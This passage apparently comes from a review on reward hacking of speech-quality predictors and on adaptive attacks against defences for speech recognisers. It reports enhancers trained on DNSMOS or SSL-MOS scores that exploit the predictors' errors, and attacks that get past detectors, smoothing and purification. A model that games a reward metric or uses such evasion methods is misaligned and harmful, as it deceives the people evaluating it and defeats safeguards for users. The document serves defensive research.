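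The same researchers had already seen this happen in the 2023 CHiME-7 contest, which they entered with an enhancer trained to raise DNSMOS. The organisers scored entries with DNSMOS before choosing four systems for a listening test. According to Close and colleagues, their entry came first on DNSMOS and last with listeners. The listening evidence is much stronger than in most of these studies, because Leglaive and colleagues, who evaluated the contest, collected 1,024 ratings per system on each scale from 32 people. On simulated conversations, one version of the entry averaged 3.53 on DNSMOS, higher than the clean originals at 2.91, and even white noise scored 2.22.

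### Learning from scores alone

Reinforcement learning needs only a metric's scores, not its gradients. The generator produces several outputs for the same input, and the program compares each score r with the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four outputs score 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.5, their advantages are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. The program then makes outputs like the fourth more likely and outputs like the first less likely, whether the fourth sounds better or the predictor has overrated it.

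Alavi and Williamson trained a small enhancer this way, using the undefended SSL-MOS predictor from their benchmark as the reward. Over three runs, the reward rose by an average of 0.26 points, while PESQ fell by 0.23, ESTOI by 0.057 and SI-SDR by 6.1 dB. The 6.1 dB fall means the distortion grew about fourfold relative to the speech.

The fall in PESQ is uncertain because it varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.17). SI-SDR fell almost as far when Alavi and Williamson used patched predictors as rewards, so much of the SI-SDR loss may come from the training method. They also did not run a listening test. But NISQA rose by 0.34, so a developer who checked the enhancer with it would have seen an improvement, which shows that checking with a second predictor is not always enough.

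### Combining several rewards

If a trick raises one score and lowers another, a reward that includes both should discourage it. In *FlowSE-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) first trained a speech enhancer on DNSMOS alone. The score rose from about 3.36 to 3.59, which they call implausible. They then combined DNSMOS with two measures that compare the output with the clean speech, one for the speaker's voice and one for the content. All three improved, and DNSMOS reached 3.55.

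That is weak evidence against reward hacking, because 3.55 is almost as high as the score they found implausible. All three measures were also part of the reward, and Wang and colleagues did not run a listening test. They report that the weights needed careful tuning.

*Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a listening test of an enhancer whose reward was the sum of DNSMOS, UTMOS and the share of words that a recogniser transcribed correctly. Listeners preferred this enhancer to the original in 71% of comparisons, but ranked a version trained on DNSMOS alone below the original. This is the best evidence that training on predicted quality can improve speech, but the test was small. 21 people each judged ten pairs, spread over ten possible match-ups, so each match-up had about 21 comparisons. If 15 of 21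 favoured the combined reward, the true preference could be anywhere from about 50% to 86%.

In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a speech synthesiser. They checked each version with UTMOS, which was not part of any reward, and with 300 paired comparisons by 30 people. The Elo ratings below come from those paired comparisons and are shown with 95% confidence intervals.

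| Reward | UTMOS | Listeners' Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4.51 | 2098 ± 101 |
| SCOREQ | 1.26 | 1675 ± 115 |
| UTMOSv2, a separately trained successor to UTMOS | 4.30 | 1915 ± 109 |
| DNSMOS | 4.41 | 2010 ± 98 |
| Distill-MOS | 4.48 | 2115 ± 94 |
| Word error rate, Distill-MOS and UTMOSv2 | 4.56 | 2125 ± 95 |

Training on SCOREQ made the synthesiser much worse. It scored 423 Elo points below the original, which on the usual scale means listeners would prefer the original about 92% of the time. Training on the combined reward avoided this but did not produce a clear improvement, and training on Distill-MOS alone did just as well. Asonitis and colleagues had left SCOREQ out of the combination because it failed on its own, so their result doesn't show that combining predictors makes an exploitable one safe to train on.

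Using DNSMOS alone as the reward did little damage here but apparently harmed the enhancer that Berdoz and colleagues trained. How badly a reward fails seems to depend on the generator and the training as well as on the predictor.

These predictors may have been unable to improve the synthesiser much. Asonitis and colleagues tested how often a predictor gives the higher score to the clip that listeners prefer. On older synthetic speech with audible defects, UTMOS agreed with listeners 89% of the time. On speech from four recent commercial systems, which lacks the obvious defects, it agreed 51% of the time, close to chance, and listeners often disagreed with one another.

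### Staying close to the clean speech

Developers of an enhancer can compare its output with a clean original during training, a safeguard that synthesisers usually lack. Close and colleagues raised SI-SDR from −29.7 to 17.7 dB by giving the clean-speech loss a weight of just 10%. A common alternative is to penalise the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. Asonitis and colleagues tried this with SCOREQ, and the synthesiser still collapsed.

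Kumar, Perrault and Williamson (2024), in *Using RLHF to align speech enhancement approaches to mean-opinion quality scores*, used both safeguards while training an enhancer to raise its NISQA score. NISQA was the easiest predictor to deceive in Alavi and Williamson's benchmark, but this enhancer shows no sign of exploiting it:

| Version | NISQA | PESQ | Segmental signal-to-noise ratio | SI-SDR |
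|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original enhancer | 4.65 | 3.39 | 10.35 dB | 20.02 dB |
| More training on squared error only | 4.66 | 3.41 | 10.74 dB | 20.14 dB |
| Squared error and NISQA reward | 4.73 | 3.39 | 10.93 dB | 20.28 dB |

The two signal measures, which were not part of the reward, improved along with NISQA, but the second row shows that extra training without NISQA would have produced much of the gain. The reward added 0.19 dB to the segmental ratio and 0.14 dB to SI-SDR, and PESQ ended 0.02 lower than without it. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether listeners could hear these differences.

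## Defences for recognisers and for quality predictors

Developers can also try to make the model harder to fool, or change the audio before it reaches the model. Most of this work concerns recognisers. Many studies test a defence only with perturbations made for the undefended model. This is an easy test, because even faint random noise destroys Carlini and Wagner's perturbations. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and includes it in the search for a perturbation, is a harder test.

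### Altering the audio

The simplest defence changes every recording slightly to disrupt any perturbation it may contain. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tested several such transformations on DeepSpeech, and all three in the table below weakened existing perturbations. The researchers then ran adaptive attacks on 50 Common Voice recordings:

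| Transformation | Success rate of the adaptive attack | Relative peak level |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | not reported | −36 dB |
| Halving the sampling rate, then restoring it | 90% | −21 dB |
| Replacing each sample with the median of its neighbours | 96% | −23 dB |
| Rounding each sample to a multiple of 256 | 100% | −9 dB |

The adaptive attacks nearly always worked, but they needed much louder perturbations. Part of that increase came from the design of the attack, because Yang and colleagues got past the rounding by allowing only perturbations that were multiples of 256. *WaveGuard* reports an attack that usually got past much coarser rounding, to multiples of 1,024, with perturbations at a mean level of −37 dB.

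### Comparing two transcripts

Other defences flag suspicious recordings without changing the transcript. Yang and colleagues' temporal dependency detector transcribes the first half of a recording separately and compares it with the start of the full transcript. The two nearly match for ordinary speech, but the first half of a recording altered to give "hey google please cancel my medical appointment" was transcribed as "he goes cancer".

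The detector had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.94 on Common Voice. This is the probability that it gives a random adversarial recording a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5.

Most of Yang and colleagues' adaptive attacks on the detector failed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats that as a warning sign. The attacks had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so they should all have succeeded eventually, if only by drowning out the speech. The paper's own attack adds two losses, one for the whole recording and the whole target, and one for the opening of the recording and the opening of the target, using openings of a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the recording at once. The attack produced the target sentence and fooled the detector every time. The median peak of the perturbation rose only from 41 to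 46 on the 16-bit scale, or about 1 dB.

WaveGuard's detector transcribes a recording before and after a transformation, and flags it if the transcripts differ too much. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, every transformation gave an accuracy of at least 98.5%. The adaptive attack then searched for perturbations that produced the target both before and after the transformation:

| Transformation | Mean relative peak level | AUC |
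|---|---|---|
| Lowering the sampling rate, then restoring it | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| Rounding to multiples of 1,024 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Filtering out low and high frequencies | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Mel inversion | −29.4 dB | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion, higher limit | −23.5 dB | 0.92 |
| Mel inversion, highest limit | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the adversarial recordings looked less suspicious than the ordinary ones. Only mel inversion and a similar method based on a model of the vocal tract withstood moderate perturbations. Mel inversion reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram, which discards the phase (the position of each wave in its cycle), and then estimates a new waveform from that. The attack's perturbations reliably survived both steps only at about 18% of the recording's peak, which most listeners would hear.

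This is a good result, but it depends on how strong the attack was. The attack's search relied on an approximate reconstruction of the waveform, and a better search might succeed with less noise. The temporal dependency detector also withstood most of its designers' attacks before other researchers developed a better attack.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and takes a vote. If the noise is much stronger than the perturbation, the model receives almost the same range of inputs with or without the perturbation, so the vote should rarely change.

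Taking a vote across noisy copies of a recording works well for a classifier with ten labels but badly for sentences. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts, so they lined up 16 transcripts in time and chose the most common word at each position. They also trained the recogniser briefly on noisy speech so that it would make fewer mistakes.

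Their adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged the gradient over 16 noisy copies in each round. They ran it on 100 LibriSpeech recordings with Deep Speech 2:

| Defence | Word error rate without an attack | Signal-to-noise ratio of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Smoothing, noise of 0.01 | 11% | 14 dB |
| Smoothing, noise of 0.02 | 14% | 8 dB |

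The attack still produced most of the target words, but with the stronger noise it needed a perturbation about nine times as large in amplitude. At 8 dB, people would hear it easily. In both smoothing settings, the perturbation was about as strong as the noise the defence added. A defender can therefore force a louder attack by adding more noise, but the recogniser will then make more errors on ordinary speech.

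Smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a noisy run keeps the word error rate below some limit with probability p, where p is more than 0.5. Then more than half of the runs will stay below that limit for any perturbation with

√(Σ δᵢ²) < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the noise level, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.9, the right side is 0.02 × 1.28, or about 0.026. Spread over the 80,000 samples of a five-second clip, a perturbation of this size has an average amplitude of only about 3 steps on the 16-bit scale, more than 50 dB below typical speech. The guarantee covers only perturbations far weaker than those the defence resisted in practice. Checking the guarantee for one recording also takes thousands of runs.

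### Adversarial training and purification

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, paired with the correct answers, to the training data. The developer has to keep making new examples because each one is fitted to the model's current weights, which change during training. Carlini and Wagner's attack took about six minutes per recording on a 2018 graphics card, so one pass through 100,000 recordings would have taken more than a year on that card. Olivier and Raj describe a 2018 attempt that used the fast gradient sign method, which needs much less computation, but they consider the resulting protection far weaker.

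Purification uses a generative model to clean the audio before it reaches the recogniser, which is left unchanged. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) describes a version in which a neural vocoder rebuilds the waveform from a mel spectrogram. Later versions use a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into speech by removing a little noise at a time. These versions add noise to cover the perturbation, then run the diffusion model to remove both.

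Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, tested purification with a diffusion model on a classifier of short spoken commands. Their adaptive attack computed gradients through the entire purification. They report up to 20% higher accuracy under attack than with adversarial training. The classifier only has to choose among a few words, so this result may not hold for whole sentences.

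In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) tried the same kind of purifier on sentences, with DeepSpeech as the recogniser. The table gives their results for 300 recordings of six to seven seconds. Each extra step adds noise before the cleaning begins.

| Purification steps | Attack success rate | Characters correct, ordinary recordings | Characters correct, attacked recordings |
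|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 86% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 74% | 36% |
| 2 | 0% | 65% | 40% |
| 5 | 0% | 47% | 44% |

Two purification steps stopped the attacker's sentence from appearing, but they did not restore the original and made transcripts of ordinary audio much worse. According to the published settings, two steps add noise with an amplitude of about 0.017, close to the stronger setting in Olivier and Raj's test. Kühne and colleagues made the perturbations for DeepSpeech alone, so the 0% attack success rate does not apply to an attacker who knows about the purifier.

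They also used the purifier to detect attacks, by comparing the transcripts before and after cleaning. It caught at least 94% of the altered recordings but flagged 19% to 24% of the ordinary ones. If one command in a thousand were an attack, a voice assistant with this detector would raise about 200 false alarms for each attack it caught.

Much of the recent work on purification protects other speech models. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes a method that chooses how much noise to add to each recording. Another method adds no noise, which preserves the sound better but takes longer and requires a large collection of adversarial audio for training.

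### Why a quality predictor needs a different defence

A developer can blur, round or rebuild the audio as long as the recogniser still gets the words right. A quality predictor's score has to follow the sound itself. With f as the predicted score and q as the listeners' MOS, a robust predictor should satisfy

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ q(x + δ) − q(x)

If listeners cannot hear the perturbation, a quality predictor's score should not change. If they can, the score should change as much as their ratings do. A predictor that ignores every small change to the samples would meet the first requirement but fail the second.

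Smoothing suits recognisers better than quality predictors. Olivier and Raj's weaker setting adds noise with an amplitude of 0.01, which raised a recogniser's word error rate by three percentage points. In Huang and Toda's listening test, that much noise was enough to make clean speech sound poor. A quality predictor would score a noisy copy of every recording, and could hardly distinguish a clean original from one that already had some hiss.

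Purification can remove the faults that a quality predictor is supposed to measure. A diffusion model that removes a perturbation may also remove background noise, and DNSMOS would then give a good background score to a recording that deserves a bad one. Similarly, according to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), purification designed to keep speech intelligible can erase the subtle traces of synthesis that models need to detect synthetic voices.

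A detector like WaveGuard's would not change the recording or its score. However, the transformation it uses also changes the quality of ordinary recordings, so a difference between the scores before and after the transformation would not by itself indicate an attack.

### Retraining DNSMOS on altered recordings

Adversarial training is easier to adapt, because the developer chooses the score that goes with each altered recording. Lin and colleagues used the perturbed VCTK-DEMAND clips from their attack on DNSMOS, along with the originals, to train a new model g. They started from the weights of the original model f and minimised

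Σ (g(x + δ) − f(x))² + Σ (g(x) − f(x))²

The first sum trains the new model to give an altered clip the score that DNSMOS gave the original. The second keeps the new model's scores for unaltered clips close to those from DNSMOS. Many speech collections have no listener ratings, so the researchers used DNSMOS scores as labels. As a result, the new model also learns any mistakes that DNSMOS makes on ordinary recordings.

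After retraining, the average error in each of the three scores fell by more than half on the altered test clips. Scores for the unaltered versions, which include real background noise, changed little, so the model did not become robust by ignoring noise altogether.

However, Lin and colleagues tested the retrained model on clips it had not seen, with perturbations they had made for the old model. The experiment does not measure whether an attacker who computed gradients through the retrained model could find equally damaging perturbations.

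Using these labels also assumes that nobody can hear the perturbations. If a perturbation is audible, training on it teaches the model to ignore audible noise. Lin and colleagues' listening test covered too few clips to show how often this happened. Another check would be to add random noise of the same strength and see whether the new model's scores still fall when listeners' scores do.

### Three rounds of attack and patching

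Alavi and Williamson made new attacks as the predictor changed. They started with an SSL-MOS predictor and ran three rounds, each with these steps:

1. Train an attacker that shifts EnCodec's representation of a recording to raise the predicted score.
2. Keep the outputs that meet their benchmark's criterion for a successful attack.
3. Train the predictor further on its original data and on pairs from all the rounds so far. Each pair consists of an attacked recording and the same recording after it has only passed through EnCodec.

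For each pair, the training loss is

max(0, 0.5 − (score of the codec output − score of the attacked version))

If the codec output scores 3.0 and the attacked version 3.4, the loss is 0.9. The loss is zero when the codec output scores at least 0.5 higher than the attacked version. Lin and colleagues instead trained their model to give both versions the same score. Neither target is based on listener ratings. Alavi and Williamson acknowledge that the attack had only a marginal effect on quality according to two other predictors, so a half-point penalty may be too harsh.

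They then trained new attackers against each predictor. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. DAC is a second neural codec. The waveform attack uses the predictor's gradients. The last column shows how well the predictor's ranking of systems matched listeners' rankings on 12 other speech datasets.

| Predictor | EnCodec | DAC | Waveform | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
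| Undefended | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| After one round | 0.05 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| After two rounds | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| After three rounds | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Trained on random shifts | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Patched against all three attacks | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

Patching reduced the average success rate of the EnCodec attack, but the results varied so much that the improvement is uncertain. After three rounds, the patched predictor was slightly easier to attack than the undefended one in two of the three runs. Patching also did not protect against other attacks. The DAC attack succeeded more often after patching, and the waveform attack still succeeded on almost every recording.

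Random shifts of the same size in EnCodec's representation worked at least as well against the EnCodec attack, without a trained attacker or a check for success. The comparison somewhat favoured the random shifts, because they supplied more than twice as many pairs. Even so, searching for real weaknesses brought no clear benefit.

Patching hardly changed the system rankings on the test set that matched the training data. But on collections with new kinds of speech, the rank correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.64 over three rounds, and it fell most on noisy speech. Alavi and Williamson suggest that a predictor trained to give perturbed audio lower scores also penalises ordinary noise too heavily. Patching against all three attacks gave the broadest protection but the worst agreement with listeners.

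### Patched predictors as training rewards

A patched predictor could still be useful if it gave a generator fewer errors to exploit. Alavi and Williamson repeated their reward training of a small speech enhancer with two of the retrained predictors and compared the results with those for the undefended one:

| Reward | Own score | PESQ | ESTOI | SI-SDR | NISQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | +0.26 | −0.23 | −0.057 | −6.1 dB | +0.34 |
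| After three rounds of patching | +0.27 | −0.03 | −0.038 | −5.8 dB | +0.30 |
| Trained on random shifts | +0.33 | +0.02 | −0.043 | −5.7 dB | +0.47 |

The patched predictor's score rose as much as the undefended one's, while PESQ fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the undefended predictor. That is encouraging, but each average comes from three runs, and the results varied enough that chance could explain the difference. The predictor trained on random shifts did as well as the patched one here too.

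Alavi and Williamson also used the patched predictor to check enhancers after training. Its average score was 3.72 for the enhancer before any reward training and 2.77 for the version that had learned to exploit the undefended predictor, but 3.99 for the version trained on the patched predictor's score. It may therefore be more useful for checking a system trained on another predictor than as a reward. They caution that it may simply give lower scores to degraded audio, since they did not match the loudness of the recordings.

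The choice of predictor matters for such checks. The waveform attack on SSL-MOS also raised the average UTMOS score by 0.80 points, although it had not targeted UTMOS. The two predictors have similar designs and training data, so they may share many errors.
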